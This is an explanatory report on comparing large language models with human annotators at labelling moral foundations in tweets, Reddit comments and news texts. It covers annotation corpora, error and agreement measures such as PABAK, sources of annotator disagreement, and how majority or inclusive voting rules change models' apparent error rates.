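# Evaluating whether large language models recognise moral content as well as human annotators do

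## Moral foundations, labelled texts and measures of error

A text has moral content when it expresses a moral concern, such as that someone is suffering or that a rule is unfair. Social scientists label large numbers of texts for such concerns, and have used the labels to predict violence at protests and to study donations after a hurricane. Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it, first with word lists, then with neural networks trained on hand-labelled examples, and more recently with large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that need only a written instruction.

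To find out whether an LLM recognises moral content as well as a person does, researchers compare its labels with those of human annotators. The results conflict, even between two papers by the same researchers. In July, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reported that LLMs miss much of the moral content that people find. In August, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reported that LLMs typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators. Both papers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collections of tweets and Reddit comments. One difference between the papers was the reference standard, the set of labels treated as correct when scoring a model or an annotator.

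### Moral foundations theory

The labels come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of why people and cultures moralise different things. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Jesse Graham helped to develop it. They were reacting to the view, made dominant by Lawrence Kohlberg, that moral judgement is reasoning about justice and matures in stages. Haidt held that quick intuitions produce most moral judgements and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. In the 2004 version of the theory, evolution gave all humans four kinds of moral intuition, about suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity, from which each culture builds its own morality. The theorists later split hierarchy into loyalty to one's group and respect for authority, which made five foundations, each with a virtue at one end and a vice at the other. The example texts below come from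 Skorski and Landowska.

| Foundation | Virtue and vice | Concern | Example text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care / harm | protecting others from suffering | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | fairness / cheating | justice, equality, not exploiting people | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | loyalty / betrayal | standing by one's own group | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
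| Authority | authority / subversion | respect for legitimate authority and tradition | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
| Sanctity (in some sources purity) | sanctity / degradation | keeping the body and sacred things free of contamination | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

Haidt later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty versus oppression. A revised questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned.

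Moral foundations theory is popular but disputed. It underlies most research on morality in text, as Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) observe in presenting a rival word list based on a different theory, morality as cooperation. Critics in psychology point out that the structure of the questionnaire results differs between cultures and between religious and non-religious respondents. They also cite longitudinal data in which people's politics predicted their later moral foundations, but not the reverse. A well-known early finding was that liberal and conservative clergy used different moral vocabularies in their sermons, but a large replication succeeded for only 30 per cent of the effects, which were about 38 times smaller than in the original. Annotators can still use the five labels, but agreement with them can show only so much, because they reflect one contested way of classifying morality.

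### Three labelled collections

The August paper draws on three English collections of labelled texts, or corpora. These are its counts; the last column divides annotations by texts.

| Corpus | Texts | Annotations | Annotators | Annotations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 33,686 tweets | 128,454 | 23, trained | 3.8 |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 17,885 comments | 61,226 | 6, trained | 3.4 |
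| News texts behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | 54,867 segments | 73,001 | 654, from a crowd | 1.3 |

Several of these figures differ from those the corpora's creators published. The number of annotators matters most, because the August paper ranks each model among the annotators.

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents 35,108 tweets from seven domains: the All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter movements, the Baltimore protests after the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and an existing collection of hateful and offensive tweets. Hoover and colleagues chose topics on which people moralise, but still found moral tweets too rare for purely random sampling. They therefore used software to score every tweet by how closely its wording resembled seed words for each of ten categories,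 the virtue and the vice of each foundation. From each domain they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets in each category, plus 500 with scores near zero, for up to 5,500 tweets before removing duplicates. As a result, the corpus is richer in moral language than its sources, especially the kind that seed words can catch.

The annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. After repeated training sessions, they worked independently, with at least three annotators per tweet. Their coding guide had three steps: decide whether a text had any moral content, pick the category that fitted best, and add any others that applied. Ten of the thirteen annotators placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale.

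Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators, while the August paper reports 23. Hoover and colleagues' breakdown of annotators per tweet adds up to 124,743 annotations on 35,071 tweets, or an average of 3.6 per tweet. The August paper has about 4 per cent fewer tweets than the published corpus but slightly more annotations, and it does not explain the ten extra annotators.

Jackson Trager and colleagues released the Reddit corpus in 2022. It contains comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. They reported 16,123 comments, about 1,800 fewer than the August paper does. At least three of six trained annotators labelled each comment. The annotators already split fairness into equality and proportionality, and they had an extra label, thin morality, for moral judgements that fit no particular foundation. With so few annotators,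 one person's habits can sway a large share of the labels.

The news texts come from the work behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021. The dictionary gives each word a numerical weight for each foundation. To obtain the weights, the researchers recruited annotators through the website Prolific, aiming for a group that resembled the US population in gender and political affiliation. After online training, each annotator received 15 randomly chosen articles and five more that everyone read. For each article, the annotator was randomly assigned one foundation and highlighted the passages that seemed to express it.

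These annotators gave only positive labels, so a researcher who needs a "no" has to infer it. If an annotator assigned to care read an article and left a sentence unhighlighted, the researcher can reasonably infer that the annotator saw no care in it. The dictionary's weights depend on this inference. A word's weight for care is the number of times it appeared in care highlights divided by the number of times annotators assigned to care saw it, so a word highlighted in 400 of 500 sightings gets 0.8. The lack of labels from the same annotator for the other four foundations gives no information, because the task offered no way to mark them. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), a paper on an automatic classifier, notes that not every article in the same data received labels for all five foundations.

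Skorski and Landowska acknowledge part of the difficulty. They write that positive labels alone cannot reliably establish whether a text in this corpus has any moral content. They still report error rates for each foundation, which require negative labels, but their paper does not explain where those labels come from. If a care highlight counted as a "no" for fairness, some of the negative labels would result from the random assignment rather than the text's content.

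Papers also differ on the size of this corpus. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* gives the same 73,001 highlights as the August paper, but reports 854 annotators and 1,010 articles instead of 654 annotators and approximately 8,000 articles. The larger article count appears to be the pool of 8,276 articles that Hopp's team downloaded. They selected 2,995 of these for annotation, and annotators covered 1,010. The figure of 654 annotators matches neither the full crowd of 854 nor the 557 annotators, with 63,958 highlights, who remain after discarding everyone who spent less than 45 minutes on the task and one person who spent too long.

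There are so few annotations per segment that, if every segment has at least one, at most 18,134 of the 54,867 segments can have more than one, so at least two-thirds have only one.

### What a model has to answer

Skorski and Landowska sent each model one text at a time, always with the same short instruction. They addressed the model as an expert in moral psychology, named Haidt's theory, and asked whether the text expressed moral values from each of the five foundations. The model had to answer true or false for each foundation in a fixed machine-readable format and add nothing else. The researchers avoided elaborate prompting because it might push a model towards marking more or fewer texts, and they noticed no significant differences when they also requested step-by-step reasoning.

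For the text about marriage in the table above, the expected reply is true for sanctity and false for the other foundations. A thoughtful reader might also mark authority as true, and annotators disagree about such cases.

Researchers must adapt human labels to fit this format. In the July paper, Skórski and Landowska merge each virtue in the Twitter corpus with its vice, so that purity and degradation both become sanctity. In the Reddit corpus they fold equality and proportionality back into fairness and treat thin morality as the absence of any foundation. Merging removes some disagreement, because two annotators now agree if one chose care and the other chose harm for the same tweet. Where several people have labelled a text, researchers must also combine their answers into one label per foundation.

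The trained classifiers in the July paper give each text a score, and a researcher can move the cut-off up or down to trade missed cases against false alarms. The LLM answers only true or false, so it yields a single pair of error rates for each foundation.

### Counting errors

Scoring treats each foundation as a separate yes-or-no problem. For example, 20 of 100 texts might express care according to the reference standard, while a model answers true for 27 of the 100.

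| | Care in the reference standard | No care in the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers true | 15 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) | 27 |
| Model answers false | 5 false negatives (FN) | 68 true negatives (TN) | 73 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that are positive, here 20 per cent. The other measures are calculated from the four inner cells. For comparison, the last column below gives the scores for a cautious annotator who reads the same 100 texts, finds 10 of the 20 positives and wrongly marks 4 of the 80 negatives as positive.

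| Measure | Formula | Model | Cautious annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 15% | 5% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 50% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 56% | 71% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 64% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 80% | 72.5% |
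| Plain accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 83% | 86% |

Recall is the share of positives that the marker finds, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of the marker's "true" answers that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. The July paper also defines a balanced error rate, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Balanced accuracy is one minus this rate.

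The model scores higher on F1 and balanced accuracy, while the annotator scores higher on precision and plain accuracy. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when positives are scarce, because someone who answered false to everything would score 80 per cent on these texts. Balanced accuracy would give that person 50 per cent, the same as guessing by coin toss, because it gives the 20 positives together as much weight as the 80 negatives. One missed positive lowers balanced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and one false alarm lowers it by about 0.6.

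When positives are rare, balanced accuracy rewards annotators for answering true more readily. Suppose an annotator thinks a text is positive with probability *p*. With 20 positives and 80 negatives, answering true raises the expected balanced accuracy if *p*/20 is greater than (1 − *p*)/80, which is true when *p* exceeds 20 per cent. This threshold always equals the prevalence, whereas the threshold for plain accuracy is 50 per cent. An annotator who marks a foundation only when it is more likely present than absent therefore maximises expected plain accuracy at the expense of balanced accuracy.

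Prevalence affects precision too. With the same error rates, missing 25 per cent of positives and wrongly flagging 15 per cent of negatives, a model given 1,000 texts with only 40 positives would find 30 of them and raise 144 false alarms. Precision would drop to 17 per cent, while balanced accuracy would stay at 80 per cent. Moral labels can be this rare in real data. Hoover and colleagues counted a label when at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. They found degradation in only 122 of 4,424 tweets about All Lives Matter (2.8 per cent), compared with 636 of 4,591 about Hurricane Sandy (13.9 per cent). In the hate-speech set, they found purity in 6 of 4,961 tweets.

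All of these figures depend on the reference standard as much as on the marker. If a different way of combining the annotators' answers turned five of the model's 12 false positives into true positives, its false negative rate would fall from 25 to 20 per cent and its false positive rate from 15 to about 9 per cent, even though the model's answers had not changed.

### Measuring agreement with PABAK

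Researchers also need a figure for how far the annotators agree with one another. The simplest is observed agreement, the share of pairs of annotators who gave a text the same answer, averaged over texts. If two annotators say true and a third says false, one pair out of three agrees. Part of any such agreement is luck, and the usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

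Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators use each answer. When nearly everyone answers false nearly all the time, chance agreement is already close to one, and kappa can be low even though people rarely differ. The studies of moral content therefore use the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half for yes-or-no labels. The formula then reduces to

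PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means that half the pairs agree.

The adjustment has a cost of its own. Let two annotators read 100 texts and mark six each, with only two texts in common. They agree on 92 texts, the two that both marked and the 90 that neither did, so PABAK is 0.84. Kappa is 0.29. Of the ten texts in which at least one of them saw the foundation, they agreed on two, and the high PABAK comes almost entirely from the texts that both left alone. The hate-speech tweets with their six cases of purity are an extreme instance: Hoover and colleagues report a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.98. (Figures for single domains are the safer ones to cite from their agreement table, since its column for the whole corpus repeats the Hurricane Sandy values in every row.)

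For single foundations, Skorski and Landowska report PABAK values from 0.52 to 0.71 on the Twitter corpus, 0.64 to 0.83 on the Reddit corpus and 0.33 to 0.44 on the news texts. By the formula above, the 0.71 for care on Twitter means that about 86 per cent of pairs agreed, and the 0.33 for care in the news texts means that about 67 per cent did. Their table also shows 1.00 for the presence of any moral content in the news texts, because the labels in that corpus are positive-only. Every annotation marks some foundation as present, so no two annotations can differ on this question.

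## What counts as moral content, and why annotators disagree

Agreement scores mean little unless the annotators were looking for the same thing. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) publish their annotators' coding guide, adapted from the Twitter corpus's guide, in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. They told annotators to decide whether a text's author was communicating a moral attitude, emotion or judgement about a person, group, issue or event, and which foundation, if any, it drew on. A definition close to theirs, but which also covers quotations, is: a text contains a moral foundation if someone praises, condemns or demands something because of that foundation's concern, whether that person is the writer or someone whose words the writer reports.

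The definition requires both an evaluation and a reason. Praise counts as much as blame, and a text can express either without using moral words. In the guide, a fan's vow to stand by a team whether it wins or loses 10–0 counts as loyalty, although the word never appears. The "fairly" in "fairly universal protocol" does not count, because it has no moral meaning there.

A morally charged topic does not by itself give a text moral content. "The court will hear the abortion case in March" is about abortion but contains no judgement. The reader's reaction is not sufficient either. A bare report of a killing may horrify a reader without containing any judgement. A text can contain a moral value that its writer does not endorse. If a politician calls marriage sacred only to win votes, the text still contains sanctity, and so does a column that quotes the politician in order to disagree. General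 approval or blame, such as "that's wrong", expresses an evaluation without giving a reason.

These invented texts test the definition on harder cases.

| Text | Foundation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Police arrested a man on Tuesday for stabbing a shopkeeper." | none | The writer reports harm without judging it |
| "Great plan, close the shelter in January. The homeless love fresh air." | care | The praise is sarcastic, and the writer blames someone for causing suffering |
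| "My opponent says migrants 'contaminate' this country. He needs a history lesson." | sanctity | The opponent condemns migrants as impure, although the writer disagrees |
| "That's just wrong." | none | The writer gives no reason |
| "Tradition is no reason to obey anyone." | none | The writer rejects authority as a reason |

Annotators could defend other answers to several of these. Readers can miss sarcasm, and Trager and colleagues told annotators to lower their stated confidence when they suspected it. An annotator looking only for the author's own attitude would not mark sanctity in the text about migrants. In the last text, a paired label such as "authority/subversion" could mislead, because some readers will answer true for any text that opposes authority, even when the writer sees nothing wrong with subversion.

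Trager and colleagues told annotators to treat a retweet as agreement with the original message. One of their examples is a retweeted CNN report of crowds chanting "No justice, no peace" after Freddie Gray's death. It was labelled non-moral in the Twitter corpus but is labelled proportionality in their new guide.

### Thin morality

Trager and colleagues use the term "thin morality" for general approval or blame, as in "What he did was absolutely wrong" or "John is a good man". They class "Yes I think that's correct" as non-moral, because the speaker is only agreeing with someone. They took the term from philosophy, where thin words such as "right", "bad" and "ought" only evaluate, while thick words such as "kind" or "cruel" also describe what is good or bad about something.

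Annotators of the Reddit corpus first looked for the foundations. They could choose thin morality only if they found none, and non-moral only if thin morality did not fit either. At least half of the annotators chose thin morality for 2,414 of the 16,123 comments (15 per cent), more than for any foundation. Care came next with 2,032. The Twitter corpus has no thin morality label, so its annotators had to put general blame under a foundation or call it non-moral.

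The boundary between thin morality and a specific moral concern such as care depends on how much the reader infers. Trager and colleagues classify a sentence about Mother Teresa's "goodness" winning her a Nobel Prize as thin morality, but a reader who knows about her work with the poor could easily have inferred care.

### Instructions for people and for models

Hoover and colleagues, who built the Twitter corpus, warned annotators about this kind of inference. In a passage that Skorski and Landowska quote, they describe a balance between using "often weak signals of moral sentiment" and avoiding "unfounded speculation" about what the author meant.

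Trager and colleagues repeat the warning in their guide and give the example of someone writing that everything going on with abortion these days is "reprehensible". This is probably a moral statement, but the foundation it expresses depends on who wrote it. It might express equality if the writer is a civil rights supporter, or sanctity if the writer is a conservative Christian. They advise annotators to rely on objective clues where possible and to record whether they are very confident, somewhat confident or not confident in the label.

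Annotators also worked with little context. They labelled each Reddit comment without reading the post it replied to. They could use a hashtag to clarify a text, but not as the only reason for a label. For example, a message about having fries with a drink, tagged #Equality, is not labelled with a moral foundation.

Skorski and Landowska's prompt has none of these rules. They ask the model only whether a foundation's values "are expressed in the text". They do not mention speculation, sarcasm, quotations or thin morality, and they give the model no way to report doubt. An annotator who marks neither equality nor sanctity in the abortion message is being cautious, as the guide instructs, while a model that marks both is arguably following its prompt. The different instructions may partly explain why, in the August paper, Claude marked foundations in some texts where no annotator did.

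Giving models the annotators' rules does not reliably bring their labels closer to the annotators' labels. Trager and colleagues wrote a prompt that defines each foundation, excludes thin morality and warns against "mind-reading". They compared it with prompts that contained labelled examples instead. Against the annotators' combined labels, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an average F1 of 0.35 with the rules and 0.25 with 20 examples. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did worse with the rules (0.25) than with 30 examples (0.30). Neither comparison includes a prompt that only asks what is expressed, so the effect of adding rules to that question is unknown.

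### Slips, ambiguous texts and stable differences

Even with identical instructions, annotators disagree for several reasons. Sometimes one makes a mistake that they would correct after rereading the text and the guide, such as overlooking a sentence or marking authority whenever a text mentions the police. Sometimes the text is ambiguous, like the abortion message, and two careful readers choose different but defensible meanings. And sometimes annotators understand a text the same way but consistently differ in what they regard as moral. One may read "follow the law" as a moral demand and another as practical advice.

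Only disagreements caused by slips mean that an annotator has missed a single correct label. An ambiguous text may have no single correct label without more context. When people differ consistently, their labels reflect the annotator as well as the text. Trager and colleagues wanted to preserve such differences, so they trained annotators to be consistent but also told them not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement.

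To compare annotators fairly, researchers need them to label the same texts. In *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024), 24 annotators each labelled the same 2,000 Reddit posts as moral or non-moral. On average, they called 64 per cent of the posts moral. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.26. These figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 66 per cent of the time.

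Golazizian and colleagues give six annotators' answers for three posts. All six saw moral content in an insult telling someone they deserved to suffer the same thing, and none saw any in a remark about a meal. They split four to two on a British expatriate's praise for a "brilliant unifying speech".

They then trained language models to predict each person's answers. In one method, a model first learned from the full labels of six annotators and then adapted to each of the others using 128 of that person's labels. Its F1 was about 2 per cent higher than that of a model trained on the full labels of all 24. This suggests that the annotators had much in common and that a fairly small sample of each person's labels could capture their differences. But both methods modelled individuals, so the comparison does not show how much worse a model would do if it ignored who the annotator was.

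Ren, Mitchell and Roughan tested this on the Twitter corpus in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). For each foundation, they trained models to predict whether each annotator had marked a tweet with the virtue, the vice or neither. All the models used BERT, a language model that converts text into numerical features. The baseline used only the tweet's text. The "tendencies" model also learned three numbers for each of the 23 annotators, showing how strongly that person leaned towards each answer. The "full" model learned a separate mapping from the text's features to the answers for each annotator. The researchers kept all labels for a given tweet together, in either the training or the test data. The table shows F1 averaged over the three possible answers, in per cent.

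| Foundation | Baseline | Tendencies | Full | Gain from baseline to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Sanctity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.6 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Knowing who the annotator is clearly improves prediction, so much of the disagreement is predictable and cannot be random carelessness. In their introduction, Ren and colleagues call the 10.2-point gain an improvement in accuracy, but it is in F1. They conclude that authority, loyalty and sanctity benefit most. These scores support that for authority and sanctity, but loyalty gains hardly more than care.

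Annotators differ partly in how readily they mark any moral foundation. Two annotators leaned towards "neither" for both care and fairness. Another two had similar tendencies for care but opposite ones for fairness, so a single measure of strictness would not describe them. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned tendencies with counts of how often each person used each label, the predictions were about as good. Error rates do not distinguish an annotator who needs stronger evidence before marking a foundation from one who fails to see it.

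Differences in moral perspective may not explain the whole gain. The annotators saw different tweets, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so part of what the model learned about a person may reflect the topics that person received. The model could also predict an annotator's habitual mistakes, such as marking authority for every mention of the police. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or background that could help separate these explanations.

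Trager and colleagues tried something similar with Reddit data, giving language models up to 30 examples of one annotator's labels. They call their results inconclusive because the ranking of methods depended on the measure. Thirty examples are also far fewer than the thousands per person in the Twitter data.

Ren and colleagues also averaged the full model's predictions for all 23 annotators to produce one answer per tweet. When compared with the annotators' combined labels, these answers scored substantially lower than those of a baseline trained on the combined labels. The researchers attribute the drop to predictions for people who had never labelled similar tweets, so it does not by itself show that the combined labels are wrong.

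### Agreement scores by foundation

Some published agreement scores look surprisingly high given this much disagreement. The table below lists Skorski and Landowska's PABAK scores alongside how often people marked each foundation. The Twitter shares, from Ren and colleagues, are percentages of individual annotations. The Reddit shares, calculated from Trager and colleagues' counts, are percentages of comments where at least half the annotators chose the label.

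| Label | Twitter PABAK | Twitter share | Reddit PABAK | Reddit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 20.4% | 0.67 | 12.6% |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 19.2% | 0.64 | equality 8.2%, proportionality 6.1% |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 13.6% | 0.82 | 3.7% |
| Authority | 0.52 | 14.4% | 0.78 | 6.5% |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 9.3% | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| Any moral content | 0.34 | – | 0.38 | – |

On Reddit, the three rarest foundations have the highest agreement scores. Sanctity scores 0.83, which means that about 91 per cent of pairs of answers match. Annotators can agree this often and still recognise sanctity poorly. Skorski and Landowska also estimate that the average Reddit annotator misses 55.4 per cent of the comments that contain sanctity and wrongly marks 3.7 per cent of those that do not.

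Both can be true if sanctity is rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 comments contain it. An annotator with those error rates finds about 13 of the 30 and wrongly marks about 36 of the other 970. If two such annotators make their mistakes independently, they will both leave about 909 comments unmarked and both mark about 7. They agree on 916 comments, which gives a PABAK of 0.83, the same as the published score. But at least one of them marks sanctity in 91 comments, and they agree on only 7 of those. Ordinary kappa would be about 0.10.

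If 400 of the 1,000 comments contained sanctity, the same two annotators, with the same ability, would have a PABAK of only 0.52 because they would have fewer easy chances to agree by leaving a comment blank.

Annotators probably do find it easier to agree about care, since it has the highest PABAK on Twitter even though it is the most common foundation there, so rarity cannot explain its score. Ren and colleagues also measured agreement on Twitter with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for missing labels, and found lower agreement on authority, loyalty and sanctity than on care and fairness. Those first three foundations have the highest PABAK on Reddit. Trager and colleagues likewise found that most of their kappa scores on Reddit were low before they adjusted for prevalence.

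Leaving texts blank inflates the scores for any moral content less, because a text counts as positive when an annotator marks any of the five foundations. Two people can disagree because of a dispute over one foundation, but they count as agreeing if each marks a different one. PABAK values of 0.38 and 0.34 mean that 69 per cent of pairs agree on Reddit and 67 per cent on Twitter. Golazizian and colleagues' 24 annotators agreed at almost the same rate, so in all three datasets about a third of pairs disagree on whether a text has moral content at all.

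### Whose judgements the corpora hold

Although the annotators in these datasets disagree, they are rather alike. All the texts are in English, even the Reddit comments on French politics. The Twitter and Reddit annotators were mostly liberal undergraduates at one private university in California, and Trager and colleagues add that the Reddit annotators came from wealthier families than the average American. The crowd that annotated the news texts was more varied, but the researchers modelled it on the US population.

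Trager and colleagues narrowed the Reddit group further. They trained 27 annotators for two months, then chose five to do most of the work, partly because their labels agreed well with other people's. (The results by annotator cover six people.) This selection probably removed some careless annotators, but it could also have removed careful ones with unusual views. Trager and colleagues caution that the corpus does not represent the range of moral concerns around the world.

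The texts also come disproportionately from writers in English-speaking countries. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites an estimate that 48 per cent of Reddit's web traffic comes from the United States and about 13 per cent from the United Kingdom and Canada combined.

A study of how language models judge moral dilemmas in English and Chinese suggests that the moral foundations may need different boundaries in other cultures. It compared 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum with 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Authority varied unexpectedly between the two sets, because the Reddit dilemmas mostly involved families and the Chinese ones institutions. Splitting authority into family and institutional authority, a distinction that Li and colleagues draw from Confucian ethics, improved their predictions of the verdicts. Language models rather than people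 labelled the foundations, so this is only indirect evidence about how Chinese annotators would label a text.

Some collections in other languages have very few annotators. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset of hate speech with moral labels, had one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English. With a single annotator, researchers cannot measure disagreement or separate that person's habits from views common among speakers of the language.

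## Reference labels made by counting votes

To score true-or-false answers, researchers need one correct answer for each text and foundation, even when the annotators disagree. The simplest way to get one is to count votes. A text is positive for a foundation under the inclusive rule if at least one annotator marked that foundation, and under the majority rule if most annotators did.

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* gives an example from the Twitter corpus. Three annotators read a tweet claiming that someone was engineering a race war in America. Two chose harm, and the other chose care and fairness. Merging harm with care gives the tweet three votes for care and one for fairness. The tweet is labelled with both foundations under the inclusive rule, but only with care under the majority rule. A model that marks only care therefore misses fairness under the inclusive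 rule but makes no mistake under the majority rule.

Some papers, including those that introduced the Twitter and Reddit corpora, require only half of the votes rather than a majority. The two rules differ when the number of annotators is even. Suppose four annotators each catch half of the positives, independently of one another. Then 69 per cent of the positives will get at least two votes, but only 31 per cent will get three or more.

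### The case for each rule

The developers of Mformer, a classifier released in 2023, chose the inclusive rule for two reasons. They argued that annotators rely on intuition, and so are more likely to miss a foundation that is present than to mark one that is absent. If so, a single vote for a foundation is often right even when the other annotators didn't mark it. They also wanted as many positive training examples as possible, and accepted noisier labels to get them.

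The second reason is weaker when the labels are used for testing. A classifier can learn from noisy examples, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of texts. But in a test, each wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error.

The inclusive rule also keeps minority readings. If one annotator out of three sees sanctity in an ambiguous text, that reading may be as defensible as the majority's.

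The main argument for the majority rule is that it filters out annotators' slips and personal habits, because with three or more annotators, no one can make a text positive alone. A majority label also clearly means that most trained readers saw the foundation in the text. Under the inclusive rule, the meaning of a positive label depends on how many people read the text, because each extra annotator can add positives but never remove them.

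The field has no single standard practice. In their August paper, Skorski and Landowska criticise both rules. They say strict majority voting removes nuanced moral content and leaves the less ambiguous cases, and they present their own estimated labels as a middle course. They also cite three earlier classifiers, including MoralBERT, as examples of the inclusive rule, but Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) report that they required 50 per cent agreement for MoralBERT.

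The choice of rule greatly changes how common each foundation appears. The table compares the inclusive shares from the Mformer paper with the shares given earlier for individual Twitter annotations and for Reddit comments where at least half the annotators agreed.

| Foundation | Twitter, individual annotations | Twitter, inclusive rule | Reddit, at least half | Reddit, inclusive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
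| Care | 20.4% | 40.6% | 12.6% | 26.5% |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 35.9% | – | 29.5% |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 31.1% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Authority | 14.4% | 33.4% | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| Sanctity | 9.3% | 22.3% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

(Reddit has no "at least half" figure for fairness because its creators counted equality and proportionality separately.)

On Reddit, sanctity is almost five times as common under the inclusive rule. For roughly four in five of the texts labelled as sanctity under this rule, fewer than half of the annotators chose that label. The same is true of about half of the texts labelled as care.

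Both rules also discard the annotators' identities. This matters most for purity, the virtue side of sanctity, where knowing the annotator raised F1 by 26.5 points in tests by Ren and colleagues. Whether a tweet counts as an expression of purity therefore depends heavily on who annotated it.

### How the rule changes a model's error rates

An invented example shows how much the rule can affect a model's score. Of 1,000 texts, 200 really express care. Three annotators each correctly mark 50 per cent of these and wrongly mark 5 per cent of the other 800, while a model correctly marks 90 per cent and wrongly marks 15 per cent. All four make their mistakes independently. The annotators' error rates are close to those that Skorski and Landowska later estimated for the Reddit annotators.

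The probability that at least one of the three annotators marks a text is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent for a true positive and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent for a true negative. The probability that at least two mark it is 50 per cent for a true positive and 0.7 per cent for a true negative. The two thresholds therefore give quite different reference standards for the 1,000 texts.

| Rule | True positives labelled positive | True negatives labelled positive | All texts labelled positive |
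|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 175 of 200 | 114 of 800 | 289 (28.9%) |
| Majority | 100 of 200 | 6 of 800 | 106 (10.6%) |

The inclusive rule labels 289 texts positive, 175 correctly and 114 incorrectly. The model marks about 158 of the correctly labelled texts and 17 of the others, or 175 in total, so its false negative rate is about 40 per cent. It also marks 125 of the 711 texts labelled negative, a false positive rate of 18 per cent.

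The model's answers are the same as before, but under the majority rule it finds 91 of the 106 positives and marks 209 of the 894 negatives as positive. Its false negative rate is now 14 per cent and its false positive rate 23 per cent.

Both rules distort the score by counting some of the model's correct answers as errors. Most of its "misses" under the inclusive rule are texts that do not express care but that an annotator labelled as care by mistake. Many of its "false alarms" under the majority rule are texts that do express care, which two or three annotators overlooked.

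The inclusive rule distorts the apparent false negative rate more for rare foundations. If only 50 of the 1,000 texts are truly positive, the rule correctly labels 44 of them as positive, but it also labels 135 of the other 950 as positive because annotators wrongly marked them. The same model still catches 90 per cent of the real cases, but its apparent false negative rate is 67 per cent. A model that is equally good at recognising every foundation can therefore look worst at the rarest ones.

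### Counting an annotator's own vote

To compare the model with people, researchers also need to score the annotators. If they score an annotator against labels that include that annotator's own votes, the comparison is unfair.

Under the inclusive rule, the annotator cannot commit a false positive, because one vote is enough to make a text positive. Even if the annotator marks care by accident, the text is labelled positive for care. The model has no vote, so it is always counted as wrong when it marks a text that no annotator marked.

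In the example with 200 true positives, each annotator marks 140 texts, 100 correctly and 40 wrongly. The next table compares one of these annotators with the model.

| Reference standard | Model: false negatives | Model: false positives | Model: balanced accuracy | Annotator: false negatives | Annotator: false positives | Annotator: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10% | 15% | 88% | 50% | 5% | 73% |
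| Inclusive rule | 40% | 18% | 71% | 52% | 0% | 74% |
| Majority rule | 14% | 23% | 81% | 25% | 7% | 84% |

The model is far better than the annotator when both are scored against the true labels, but the annotator scores slightly higher under both voting rules. Under the majority rule, the annotator can have false positives, but their vote is still one of three and often decides the label. A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage by scoring each annotator only against the other annotators' labels.

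### The July 2025 study

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska used the inclusive rule to label 34,924 tweets and 17,885 Reddit comments. They compared prompted LLMs with a classifier trained for the task, but did not score individual annotators.

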